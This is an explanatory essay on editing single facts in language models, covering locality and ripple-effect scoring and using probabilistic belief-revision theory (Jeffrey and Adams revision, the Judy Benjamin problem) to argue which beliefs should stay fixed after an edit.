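# Which beliefs should stay fixed when one fact is edited in a language model

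## What it means to edit one fact in a language model

Model editing changes a trained language model so that it expresses one fact differently and otherwise behaves as before. The usual reason for an edit is that a fact has gone out of date. In a Stanford lecture, *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Mitchell (2022) showed three models that still named Theresa May as prime minister of the United Kingdom after Boris Johnson had replaced her. Training a new model for every such change usually costs far too much, so researchers look for ways to correct the single answer. Many methods, including ROME and MEMIT, alter a small part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

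The hard part of that definition is "otherwise behaves as before". Some other answers should change along with the edited one, and specifying which ones requires some technical concepts.

### The fact and the edit request

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, the GPT models studied in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reliably predict "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a model gives "Cowboy" a probability of 0.9 after "Beyoncé's latest album is", and then gives "Carter" 0.95, the probability of "Cowboy Carter" is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The model uses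 the same weights for every prompt, so changing them to edit one fact can also change answers that the editor meant to leave alone.

Editing papers represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). An edit request names a new object for the same subject and relation. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as (s, r, o → o\*). Some requests add an object without replacing one. For example, a person can have several siblings, so adding one should leave the others in place.

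In practice, a model edit changes the output for one prompt from an undesired answer to a desired one, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. The triple looks like a statement about the world, but the request gives the editing method no source, supporting evidence or reason for the change. Many test requests are deliberately false ("The Space Needle is in London"), because a model cannot already have learned a falsehood that nobody wrote down.

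### Three scores

Researchers usually grade an edit on three things. *Success*, which many papers call efficacy or reliability, is whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. *Generalisation* is whether it also gives that answer when the prompt is reworded. *Locality*, or specificity, is whether the edit leaves out-of-scope facts unchanged.

Meng and colleagues defined these scores exactly for a set of false edits. An edit succeeds if the new object is more probable than the old one as a completion of the edited prompt, and generalisation applies the same comparison to paraphrases of that prompt. To measure locality, they collected nearby subjects for which the old object is true and counted how often it remained more probable than the new one. One of their edits changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. With two of the editing methods they compared, the model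 then also wrote that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in medicine.

No single score is enough to judge an edit. When Meng and colleagues continued training GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on the new statement, the edit succeeded every time and carried over to 96.6% of paraphrases. But locality fell from 83.0% to 10.3%, because the model now gave the new answer for nearly everyone.

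Newer papers often define locality as preserving the model's original output. *ALOE* (2026) compares the text that the model generates for out-of-scope prompts before and after the edit, and *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) counts any deviation from the original model's answer as a violation. Under this definition, even a wrong answer has to stay the same, whereas Meng and colleagues test whether the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the edited one.

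Both tests are pass-or-fail, so they can miss large changes in probability. Suppose the correct answer for some neighbouring subject drops from probability 0.9 to 0.3 while every rival stays below 0.3. The edit passes because the most probable answer is unchanged, even though the model's confidence in an unrelated fact has fallen sharply. Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the two probabilities alongside their success rate, which catches some of these changes.

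### What "change nothing else" leaves open

To compute a locality score, someone must first decide which facts are out of scope. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) open *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* with an edit that changes Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The league he plays in must also change, since Inter Miami does not play in the French league, but his mother's name must stay the same. It is harder to decide whether his country of residence should change. A footballer who joins a club in Florida almost certainly moves to the United States, but nothing in the edit guarantees it. Cohen and colleagues are inconsistent on this point, first listing his residence among the facts that the edit modifies and later writing only that the edit "might" affect it.

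Mitchell gives similar cases for the change of prime minister. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" needs a new answer, although its wording is far from the edited question. "Where did Boris Johnson go to university?" should keep its old answer, even though it mentions Johnson. "Who is the UK deputy PM?" may or may not need a new answer, because a new prime minister often, but not always, brings a new deputy. Mitchell says that edits fail in practice on questions of this sort.

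Cohen and colleagues call the changes that an edit implies its *ripple effects*. The term has since widened to cover any change in other facts that follows an edit, so it helps to separate *required* ripple effects, which the edited fact implies, from *unwanted* ones, which it does not. Some edits have many more required effects than others. Moving Rome from Italy to France would also change the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city's inhabitants, and much else, while giving the musician Prince an extra sibling would change little outside his family.

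To score such effects, Huang and colleagues sort the facts around an edit into two separate sets, one to update and one to preserve. This works for Messi's league and his mother, but it leaves no place for a fact that should become somewhat more or less likely. Hase and colleagues argue that such facts are common. If the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the model should drop the old address, but several replacements are possible and there is little reason to favour one over another. If biologists discover a new species and a model learns that it is a vertebrate, the probability that the animal is venomous should shift, though experts could reasonably disagree about how much. These cases call for degrees of belief, which the labels "update" and "preserve" cannot express.

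### Credences and conditional probabilities

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proposition is what a sentence claims, whatever words express it. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 99% credence that Paris is in France. Someone with that credence believes very strongly that Paris is in France, which is different from holding a belief about chances.

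The *marginal probability* of A, written P(A), is the credence in A with nothing supposed. The *conditional probability* P(A|B) is the credence in A on the supposition that B is true, and equals P(A and B) divided by P(B) whenever P(B) is above zero. Let B be the proposition that Arthur Green, a name from the test data of Hase and colleagues, studied at a certain school of architecture, and let A be the proposition that he is an architect. With invented numbers, a full set of credences might look like this:

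| | B: he studied there | not-B: he did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: he is an architect | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| not-A: he is not | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The table's margins give the marginal probabilities: P(A) is 0.36 and P(B) is 0.40. Each conditional probability comes from a single column. He is an architect in 0.30/0.40 of the cases in which he studied there, so P(A|B) is 0.75. In the other column, P(A|not-B) is 0.06/0.60, or 0.10. Credences are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability, which here means that they all fit into one such table.

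With the table, we can give a graded answer to the kind of question the two-set scheme could not handle. Suppose an edit raises P(B), the probability that Arthur went to the school, to 0.95 and leaves both conditional probabilities unchanged. Then P(A) becomes 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.72. The edit should therefore make it much more likely, but not certain, that Arthur is an architect.

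### Text probabilities are not credences

A language model's output is also a conditional probability. The probability of the word "architect" after the prompt "Arthur studied at the school of architecture and works as an" is easy to confuse with P(A|B) because the notation is similar, but it is a different quantity. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) distinguishes output probabilities, which apply to tokens, from credences, which apply to propositions.

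Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example of a change in wording without a change in meaning. After one prompt, a model might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording that carries the same information, the probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.40. The two phrases mean the same thing, and their total probability is 0.60 both times. A locality test that compared only the most probable phrase would register a change even though the probability of that meaning stayed the same.

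The bar also means something different in the two cases. In P(A|B), B is a supposition about the world, whereas in a text probability it is a piece of writing to continue, and its style affects the result. The same sentence about Arthur might open a biography or a comic novel, and a good predictor of text would continue it differently in each.

Getting from text to credence therefore takes a bridge. Hofweber and colleagues propose to ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "sure", "indeed"), do the same for all the ways of dissenting, and define the credence in p as

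credence(p) = assent / (assent + dissent).

If a model assigns a total probability of 0.6 to assenting answers, 0.2 to dissenting ones, and 0.2 to evasions, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Leaving evasions out of the denominator keeps them from counting as doubt. The proposal measures credence through the model's answers, and its proponents accept that it would fail for a model able to lie.

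Another problem is that a model can express uncertainty in two ways. Hase and colleagues note that it can put probability 0.8 on the answer "Cowboy Carter", or probability 1 on the answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An edit that raises the probability of the bare answer to 0.95 may not change the confidence the model states in words. It is also disputed whether language models have credences at all, but any test of an edit against the rules of probability has to assume some way of inferring credences from the model's outputs.

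Unedited models do not fully obey the rules of probability either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured single and conditional probabilities separately and checked whether they could belong to one joint distribution. At most 0.21% of the measured pairs were exactly consistent, although the typical pair needed only a modest adjustment. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found substantial incoherence in models' forecasts. So when coherence is used to judge an edited model, some of the error was there before the edit.

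### Perfect isolation

An edit can change a model's response to one string of text and nothing else. Mitchell describes a simple baseline in which a program checks each question against a cache of edits, returns the stored answer if it finds a match, and otherwise returns the original model's output. If only exact matches count, the cache is a lookup table. "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" now yields Boris Johnson, but every other string yields what it did before, including "Who is the UK PM?", which still yields Theresa May. This breaks no rule of probability, because a model's distribution after one prompt does not constrain its distribution after a differently worded one. The edit has perfect success and locality but no generalisation. Real methods can come close to this. In the tests in *ALOE*, GRACE, a method that stores edits, applied them to almost no reworded prompts.

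At the level of propositions, the same isolation is impossible. The numbers in Arthur's table obey the equation

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not-B) × P(not-B).

Suppose someone learns that the school turns out fewer architects than its name suggests, and lowers P(A|B) from 0.75 to 0.50. If P(B) and P(A|not-B) stay the same, P(A) falls from 0.36 to 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.26. P(A) could instead stay at 0.36 if P(B) rose to 0.65, which would mean becoming more confident that Arthur attended the school because its graduates are less often architects. It could also stay at 0.36 if P(A|not-B) rose to about 0.27. All three choices give a coherent table, so coherence doesn't determine which one to make.

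Most people would let P(A) fall. That choice follows from *probabilistic modularity*, the condition that revising P(A|B) leaves P(B), P(A|not-B) and the probabilities of finer details within each case unchanged. One such detail is the chance that Arthur designs bridges, given that he went to the school and became an architect. Philosophers call the condition Adams revision, rigidity or conservativeness. *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules* (Dietrich, List and Bradley, 2014) uses "conservativeness" for the general demand that beliefs the new information does not address should not change.

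Modularity is a plausible standard for a model edit because it is stricter than coherence and looser than the lookup table. It is not yet settled whether the beliefs it holds fixed are the right ones for all kinds of edit, only some, or none, or how close edited models come to meeting the standard.

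## The modularity condition and the beliefs it fixes

Let P stand for a set of credences before a revision and P′ for the credences after it. When the revision gives P(A|B) a new value, probabilistic modularity makes two demands on everything else. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, calls them Independence and Rigidity:

- Independence: P′(B) = P(B).
- Rigidity: for every proposition X, P′(X|A and B) = P(X|A and B), P′(X|not-A and B) = P(X|not-A and B), and P′(X|not-B) = P(X|not-B).

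Independence leaves the credence in the condition unchanged. Rigidity preserves the probabilities conditional on each of three cases: B with A, B without A, and not-B. Since X can be any proposition, the last equation preserves P(A|not-B) along with every other probability conditional on not-B.

Once P(A|B) has its new value, only one set of credences meets both demands:

P′(X) = P(X|A and B) × P′(A|B) × P(B) + P(X|not-A and B) × P′(not-A|B) × P(B) + P(X and not-B).

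This is the formula for Adams revision. Bradley (2005) introduced the rule formally in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* and named it after Ernest Adams, a philosopher who worked on the logic of conditionals. Classical Bayesian theory barely covered cases where people change a conditional belief without first learning some plain fact. In the 2007 paper, Bradley describes being told that a magpie with young in its nest may dive-bomb an intruder who disturbs it. His credence that a magpie would attack, given that it had young, rose considerably. He saw no reason to change his belief about how many magpies have young, because he had learned nothing about that.

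### Revising a conditional probability

Take Arthur Green again, with rounder numbers. B is "Arthur studied at the architecture school" and A is "Arthur is an architect". Let P(B) be 0.5, P(A|B) 0.8 and P(A|not-B) 0.1. Now suppose an edit lowers P(A|B) to 0.4. Adams revision gives the following credences:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Studied there, is an architect | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Studied there, is not an architect | 0.10 | 0.30 |
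| Did not study there, is an architect | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Did not study there, is not an architect | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The rule halves the first row, triples the second and leaves the other two unchanged. P(B) stays at 0.5 and P(A|not-B) at 0.1, so P(A) must fall from 0.45 to 0.25.

The revision preserves proportions within a group, but it can change the probabilities of finer details. If a quarter of the school's architects design bridges, a quarter still do after the revision. But the probability that Arthur is one of these bridge designers drops from 0.10 to 0.05, because he is now less likely to be an architect from the school.

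The edit also changes the conditionals in the other direction. P(B|A) falls from 0.40/0.45 = 0.889 to 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. P(B|not-A) rises from 0.182 to 0.4, because "Arthur is not an architect" is now much weaker evidence that he went elsewhere.

So "leave the other conditionals alone" cannot mean all of them, because holding them all fixed would block the edit. P(B|A) fixes the ratio of the first row to the third, P(B|not-A) fixes the ratio of the second to the fourth, and P(A|not-B) fixes the ratio of the third to the fourth. With the original values, these ratios are 8, 2/9 and 1/9. The odds of A given B must then be 8 × (1/9) ÷ (2/9), which is 4 to 1, so P(A|B) stays at 0.8. Changing it means changing at least one of the other three, and modularity allows the two that are conditional on A or not-A to change.

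### Revising the fact itself

Most edit requests name a fact, such as where Arthur studied, and say nothing about how facts depend on one another. Suppose an edit raises P(B) from 0.5 to 0.95. Nothing in the request bears on how often the school's students become architects, or on how often other people do, so P(A|B) and P(A|not-B) should stay at 0.8 and 0.1. As in the earlier example with Arthur, P(A) must then rise:

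P′(A) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.765.

An editor who thinks of Arthur's occupation as a separate fact might want P(A) to stay at 0.45. But if P(B) is 0.95 and P(A|not-B) is still 0.1, keeping P(A) at 0.45 requires P(A|B) to be (0.45 − 0.005)/0.95, or about 0.47. The model would then no longer believe that the school mostly produces architects. Changing P(A|not-B) would not restore the old P(A|B), because only 0.05 of the probability now lies outside B. Even if P(A|not-B) fell to zero, P(A|B) would rise only to about 0.474.

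A locality test that lists Arthur's occupation among the facts to preserve therefore scores the model that has damaged its general knowledge of the school above the model that has reasoned correctly. This would happen even in a pass-or-fail test that scores only the most probable answer, because correct reasoning raises the probability of "architect" from below 50% to above 50%.

The right value for P(A) also depends on the model. In another model P(A|B) might be 0.3, because its training text described the school as a place where people mostly study art history. If P(A|not-B) is still 0.1, the same edit should raise that model's P(A) from 0.20 to only 0.29. A single answer key for both models would be wrong for at least one of them. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of background beliefs, and in 2024 they knew of no editing work that had checked a model's background beliefs before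 judging its response to an edit.

### Four revision rules

The two examples call for different rules. Dietrich and colleagues place both rules in a family of four that differ in what the believer learns. A *partition* is a list of cases of which exactly one is true, such as "rain", "snow" and "dry". Let B₁, B₂, … be the cases of one partition and A₁, A₂, … the cases of another.

Bayes's rule applies when someone learns that B is true:

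P′(X) = P(X|B).

Jeffrey revision applies when someone learns a new probability bⱼ for each case Bⱼ, without necessarily becoming certain of any:

P′(X) = Σⱼ P(X|Bⱼ) × bⱼ.

Adams revision in its general form applies when someone learns a new probability aᵢⱼ for each Aᵢ conditional on each Bⱼ:

P′(X) = Σᵢⱼ P(X|Aᵢ and Bⱼ) × aᵢⱼ × P(Bⱼ).

For example, someone might learn that the probability of rain is 0.9 after a "rainy" forecast and 0.3 after a "dry" one. They can't infer anything from this about how often forecasters predict rain.

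Dual-Jeffrey revision applies when someone learns a complete new distribution cⱼ over everything that might be true within each case Bⱼ:

P′(X) = Σⱼ cⱼ(X) × P(Bⱼ).

| Rule | What the revision sets | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | The probability of B, to 1 | All probabilities conditional on B |
| Jeffrey | The probability of each B-case | All probabilities conditional on a B-case |
| Adams | The probability of each A-case conditional on each B-case | The probability of each B-case, and all probabilities conditional on an A-case and a B-case together |
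| Dual-Jeffrey | All probabilities conditional on a B-case | The probability of each B-case |

The edit that raised P(B) to 0.95 was a Jeffrey revision on the partition "B, not-B". The edit that lowered P(A|B) was an Adams revision, though the general formula seems to require a new conditional probability for not-B as well. Dietrich and colleagues avoid this by treating each possibility outside B as a separate case. Since each of these cases contains only one possibility, there is no probability to redistribute within it, and everything outside B keeps its old probability.

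When Jeffrey revision changes the probability of a fact, it keeps the probabilities of other things given that fact, but it can change the probability of the fact given those other things. In an example from the same working paper, an employer called Ann thinks that a candidate, Bob, has a probability of 1/2 of being competent, and that competent people have previous work experience with probability 0.8 and incompetent people with probability 0.2. Learning that Bob has experience would raise the probability that he is competent to 0.8. Before she finds out, she notices that his letter is badly written, and lowers the probability that he is competent to 1/8. She still thinks experience is as common among competent and incompetent people as before, but the probability that Bob is competent, given that he has experience, is now only 4/11, and Ann turns him down even after reading that he has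 worked before.

The four rules overlap. Bayes's rule is Jeffrey revision with probabilities 1 and 0, and when the number of possibilities is finite, dual-Jeffrey revision is Adams revision with the finest possible A-cases. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2012), in *A Joint Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, add that Jeffrey and dual-Jeffrey revision together can reach any credences that give every possibility a nonzero probability. Jeffrey revision resets the probabilities of the B-cases, dual-Jeffrey revision resets all probabilities conditional on them, and the two steps can be taken in either order.

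That decomposition is useful for interpreting an edited model, such as the one that raised P(B) to 0.95 and left P(A) at 0.45. Its change splits into a Jeffrey step, which raises P(A) to 0.765, and a dual-Jeffrey step, which lowers P(A|B) from 0.8 to 0.47 and brings P(A) back to 0.45. The editor asked only for the Jeffrey step, so the dual-Jeffrey step is damage. A test that compared P(A) before and after the edit would show no change.

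### Why an edit cannot keep everything it permits

So far the choice of what to keep has rested on intuition about Arthur. Dietrich and colleagues try to derive that choice from general principles. They start with a set of *worlds*, each a complete description of how things might be at some level of detail. Arthur's table has four worlds. A *belief state* assigns a probability to every world, and the probabilities add up to 1.

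They then define an *input* as the set of belief states that the new information permits. For example, "P(B) is 0.95" is the set of all belief states in which B has probability 0.95, whatever they assign to everything else. "P(A|B) is 0.4" and "A and B are positively correlated" are also inputs. A smaller set is a stronger input. The strongest consistent input contains a single belief state and so fixes every credence, while the weakest contains all belief states and so allows every credence to stay as it was. The definition is deliberately abstract, because describing inputs as events that someone observes would have favored Bayes's rule over the other rules.

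A revision rule takes an old belief state and an input and returns a new belief state. Dietrich and colleagues impose two requirements on it. *Responsiveness* says that the new belief state must be one that the input permits. This is the formal counterpart of a successful edit. *Conservativeness* says that if the input is silent on a conditional probability, the rule must keep that probability as it was. It corresponds roughly to locality. (A marginal probability counts as a conditional one here, with a condition that is true in every world.)

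Which beliefs stay fixed depends on what "silent" means. A natural definition is that an input is silent on a probability if it allows that probability to take any value from 0 to 1. Dietrich and colleagues call this *weak silence*. It captures what people usually mean when they ask for an edit that changes nothing else, which is that a probability should keep its old value if the request allows any value.

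No rule can satisfy that instruction, as the edit to Arthur's schooling shows. The input "P(B) is 0.95" is compatible with any value of P(A), so P(A) should stay at 0.45. It is also compatible with any value of P(A|B), so P(A|B) should stay at 0.8. But both can't stay fixed, because the probability that Arthur studied there and is an architect would be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and P(A), the probability that he is an architect, can't be lower than that.

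Dietrich and colleagues state that, with three or more worlds, no responsive rule that covers all Jeffrey inputs can keep every probability on which the input is weakly silent. However, their proof needs at least four worlds. In a four-world case, w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ have probabilities 1/4, 0, 3/4 and 0, and the input sets the combined probability of w₁ and w₂ to 1/2.

1. Given that w₁ or w₂ is true, w₁ had probability 1. The input permits any value here, so the rule must keep it. That leaves w₂ at 0. In the same way, w₃ had probability 1 given that w₃ or w₄ is true, so w₄ stays at 0 as well.
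2. Since w₂ and w₄ both have probability 0, one of w₁ and w₃ must be true.
3. Given that w₁ or w₃ is true, w₁ had probability 1/4. The input permits any value here too, so w₁ must stay at 1/4.
4. The joint probability of w₁ and w₂ is therefore 1/4, but the input set it to 1/2.

The clash does not occur with only three worlds. An input that fixes the combined probability of two of them also fixes the probability of the third. It leaves completely open only the probabilities conditional on the pair, which Jeffrey revision keeps anyway. But any model that people would want to edit has beliefs about far more than three possibilities.

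Therefore, no algorithm can in general add a new fact to a model and change nothing else. A locality score that penalises any change in neighbouring probabilities will always penalise some coherent responses, and a perfect score on enough neighbours would be a sign that the model had become incoherent.

The result still allows many beliefs to stay fixed. When P(A|B) equals P(A|not-B), changing P(B) does not change P(A). This presumably holds for the name of Arthur's mother, which has nothing to do with where he studied. An editor can reasonably require a fact to stay fixed if the model treats it as independent of the edited one, but not merely because the request doesn't mention it.

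When the input is certain, the formal conflict disappears, but the practical lesson still holds. If the input is that B is true, conservativeness applies only to probabilities conditional on B or on something that implies B, and Bayes's rule preserves all of those. P(A) is not one of them, and it rises from 0.45 to 0.8.

### Strong silence and the uniqueness theorems

Dietrich and colleagues respond by protecting fewer beliefs. An input is *strongly silent* on P(A|B) if that probability can take any value even after the rest of the belief state is settled. The rest consists of the probability of B and the proportions inside three cases: A and B, B without A, and not-B. Independence and Rigidity protect these quantities.

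We can test for strong silence by taking a belief state that the input permits, changing only the probability in question, and checking whether the input still permits the result. For example, if the input is "P(B) is 0.95", we can start from the belief state that Jeffrey revision produces, in which P(A|B) is 0.8 and P(A) is 0.765.

- Changing P(A|B) to any other value, with P(B) held at 0.95, obviously leaves P(B) at 0.95. The input is strongly silent on P(A|B), so a conservative rule keeps it.
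- Changing P(A) from 0.765 back to 0.45, with the proportions among architects and among non-architects held fixed, brings P(B) down to about 0.89. The input forbids that. It is not strongly silent on P(A), so a conservative rule may change P(A).

The same test gives the right results for the edit that set P(A|B) to 0.4. P(B) can change without affecting the proportion of architects among the school's students, so the input is strongly silent on P(B) and the rule keeps it fixed. But returning P(A) to 0.45, with the proportions among architects and non-architects held fixed, would raise P(A|B) to 0.62.

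Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with silence defined in this way, each kind of input has exactly one responsive and conservative revision rule. For Bayesian inputs it is Bayes's rule, and for Jeffrey, Adams and dual-Jeffrey inputs it is the revision rule of the same name. The journal version, *Belief revision generalized* (Dietrich, List and Bradley, 2015), proves the results for Bayes and Jeffrey but states the other two without proof, so the full argument for Adams revision is in the 2014 working paper.

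Half of the proof is short. By the rules of probability, any new belief state satisfies

P′(X) = Σᵢⱼ P′(X|Aᵢ and Bⱼ) × P′(Aᵢ|Bⱼ) × P′(Bⱼ).

When the input gives new values for the middle factor, responsiveness requires the rule to use them. The input is strongly silent on the other two factors, so conservativeness requires the rule to keep their old values. Substituting all three gives the Adams formula as the only possible result. The argument for Jeffrey revision is the same, except that there are two factors, P′(X|Bⱼ) and P′(Bⱼ), and the input supplies the second.

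The other half of the proof has to show that each rule is conservative. This requires finding every probability on which an input is strongly silent and checking that the rule preserves it. For a Jeffrey input, these are exactly the probabilities whose condition lies inside a single case of the partition. For a dual-Jeffrey input, they are the probabilities of one group of cases given a larger group. An Adams input is strongly silent on probabilities of both types. Different pairs of partitions can describe the same Adams input, so Dietrich and colleagues also have to prove that the result doesn't depend on which pair is used.

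Earlier justifications relied on choosing the permitted belief state closest to the old one. This requires a measure of distance, and the measure that yields Adams revision, an inverted form of relative entropy, differs from the one usually used for Bayes and Jeffrey. The newer proof has the advantage of deriving all four rules from the same two requirements. Anyone who accepts these requirements for ordinary Bayesian learning has no obvious reason to reject them for learning a conditional probability.

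Many edit requests are looser than any of these inputs. The success score of Meng and colleagues, for example, requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, which leaves the final probability open. A request that puts P(B) at 0.95 or higher is still strongly silent on P(A|B) and P(A|not-B), so a conservative rule keeps both, and P(A) must end up between 0.765 and 0.8. The exact value depends on how far the method raises P(B), which the uniqueness theorems don't determine. A test with one correct probability for the neighbouring fact therefore has to calculate it from the probability that the edited fact actually reached.

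### What the editor has to supply

The theorems specify how to respond to an input, but someone must first decide which input an edit request represents. Suppose the request is to raise the model's belief that Arthur is an architect (A) from 0.45 to 0.95. Read as a Jeffrey input on "architect, not an architect", the request leaves P(B|A) and P(B|not-A) unchanged, so the model should also become more confident that Arthur went to the school (B), with P(B) rising from 0.5 to about 0.85. But the editor might instead mean that Arthur is very likely to be an architect wherever he studied. That is an Adams input, which sets both P(A|B) and P(A|not-B) to 0.95 and leaves P(B) at 0.5. Both readings give the same answer to the edited question and satisfy the two requirements. Choosing between them requires information missing from the request, such as which fact causes which.

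On Independence, Douven and Romeijn (2009) point out in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* that Adams revision is a special case of Jeffrey revision. To lower P(A|B) to 0.4, one can apply Jeffrey's rule with new probabilities of 0.2 for "studied there and is an architect", 0.3 for "studied there and is not", and 0.5 for "did not study there". This gives the same table as before. The only difference is that the person using Jeffrey's rule states outright that P(B) stays at 0.5, while Adams revision builds this in. Douven and Romeijn think the difference matters little. McNamara (2024) proves in *Learning 'If'* that Adams revision on a simple conditional equals Jeffrey revision in a more finely divided space of possibilities.

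This limits what the uniqueness theorem can show, because the theorem derives Independence from the assumption that the believer has learned only the new value of P(A|B). If the news also carries information about B, then the believer has learned more than "P(A|B) is 0.4", and P(B) may have to change. Bradley doubts that evidence about a condition is always separate from evidence about what follows from it, and he treats the rules as tools that require judgement.

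In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues against rigidity on the grounds that how someone learns a proposition can change probabilities conditional on it. Suppose Al and Betty each toss a fair coin. If you learn from a sign that at least one landed heads, and see neither coin, the probability that both did is 1/3, the same as your earlier probability of two heads given at least one. Suppose instead that you see one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while a curtain hides the other. You again learn that at least one landed heads, but the probability of two heads given that fact is now 1/2.

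The usual reply is that you learned something more specific, that the coin you were watching landed heads, and that conditioning on this gives 1/2 without violating Rigidity. Yablo accepts that one can nearly always redescribe the evidence this way, but he thinks the redescription tends to come after the fact and gives a reasoner little guidance beforehand.

The reply seems good enough for model edits. A request of the form "subject, relation, new object" supplies only a proposition, so it is much more like the sign than the glimpse of a coin. Yablo agrees that ordinary conditioning is right for this kind of bare learning. Rigidity is therefore a sensible default for the edits that researchers test, though the case for departing from it would be stronger if a request included the evidence for the new fact.

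## Whether learning a conditional should change belief in its condition

Philosophers who reject part of the modularity condition mostly reject Independence, the requirement that P(B) stay the same when P(A|B) changes. Their dispute centres on a puzzle from van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981).

Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, is lost during war games. The terrain is half Blue and half Red, and each half has a headquarters area and a Second Company area. Judy thinks the four areas are equally likely, so her credence is 1/2 that she is in Blue territory and 1/4 that she is in each Red area. A duty officer radios that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its headquarters area. The radio then fails, so she learns nothing else. How confident should she now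 be that she is in Blue territory?

Here "Red" is the condition B and "headquarters area" is A, and the message raises P(A|B) from 1/2 to 3/4. Adams revision gives 3/8 to the Red headquarters area and 1/8 to the Red second company area, and leaves Blue at 1/2. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, report that when van Fraassen informally asked many audiences what the probability of Blue should be after the message, they overwhelmingly answered 1/2.

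### The smallest change, measured by relative entropy

A popular principle of belief revision gives a different answer. It tells a believer to satisfy the new information while changing as little as possible, and it usually measures the change by *relative entropy*:

D(P′, P) = Σ P′(w) × log(P′(w)/P(w)),

where the sum runs over all worlds w and the logarithm is natural. The measure is zero when the two belief states agree and positive otherwise. Minimising it reproduces Bayes's rule and Jeffrey revision for the inputs those rules cover, which is a good part of its appeal.

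Let x be Judy's new credence in Blue. The officer's message splits the remaining 1 − x in the ratio 3 to 1, so the Red headquarters area gets ¾(1 − x) and the Red second company area gets ¼(1 − x). Substituting these and the old values gives

D = x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(1 − x) + ¾(1 − x) log 3.

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so log(2x) − log(1 − x) = ¾ log 3. That means 2x/(1 − x) = 3^0.75, or about 2.28, and x is about 0.533.

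So Judy becomes more confident that she is among friends because of something she heard about enemy territory. A more lopsided report strengthens the effect. If the officer had put the probability at 7/8, her credence in Blue would rise to 0.58, and as his figure approaches 1, hers approaches 2/3. Only an even split leaves her credence at 1/2. Van Fraassen joked that the danger was leading her into wishful thinking.

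The probability of Blue rises because lowering the probability of Red reduces the total relative entropy, which the update minimizes. The total is the sum of two terms. The first measures the change in the balance between Blue and Red, and the second measures the change in beliefs within Red, multiplied by the *new* probability of Red. The message fixes the change within Red at 0.131. If Judy keeps Red at 0.5, the first term is zero and the total is half of 0.131, or 0.0654. If she lowers Red to 0.467, the first term rises to 0.0021 but the second falls to 0.0611, so the total drops to about 0.0633.

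### Reversing the arguments

Douven and Romeijn show that the effect disappears when the two belief states trade places in the formula. Inverse relative entropy is

D(P, P′) = Σ P(w) × log(P(w)/P′(w)).

The weights are now the old probabilities, so the penalty for changing beliefs within Red is multiplied by 1/2 whatever Judy comes to think, and doubting that she is in Red doesn't reduce it. The only terms that depend on x are −½ log x and −½ log(1 − x), and their sum is smallest at x = 0.5. The same reasoning works for any starting value of P(B), so minimising inverse relative entropy gives Adams revision.

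The choice is wider than these two. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, study a family of measures called f-divergences, which includes both and infinitely many others. All of them lead to Jeffrey revision when the news is a new probability for a plain fact. For a new conditional probability they come apart. Applied to Judy's case, the general formula in the paper gives these results:

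| Measure of change | Credence in Blue after the message |
|---|---|
| Inverse relative entropy | 0.500 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.517 |
| Relative entropy | 0.533 |
| χ²-divergence | 0.556 |

What counts as "change as little as possible" therefore depends on how change is measured, and someone who uses the principle to justify keeping P(B) has already chosen a measure that keeps it. Some natural measures do worse than any in the table. Minimizing squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between old and new probabilities, doesn't even give the same results as Jeffrey revision. Eva and colleagues recount Levinstein's example of a person who is sure that ghosts don't exist, glimpses a car, and becomes confident that it isn't red. Under this measure, she should also become unsure whether ghosts exist.

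Eva and colleagues appeal to accuracy to choose one measure on principle. Suppose a belief state scores −log of the probability it gave to the actual world, so that a lower score is better. A believer who has to move to some permitted belief state P′ could choose the one with the lowest expected score under her old beliefs P. That expected score, −Σ P(w) log P′(w), differs from inverse relative entropy only by an amount that does not depend on P′, so her choice will match Adams revision. However, the argument depends on using the logarithmic score. With the Brier score, an equally respectable rule based on squared errors, the same reasoning leads back to squared Euclidean distance and the problem with the ghosts.

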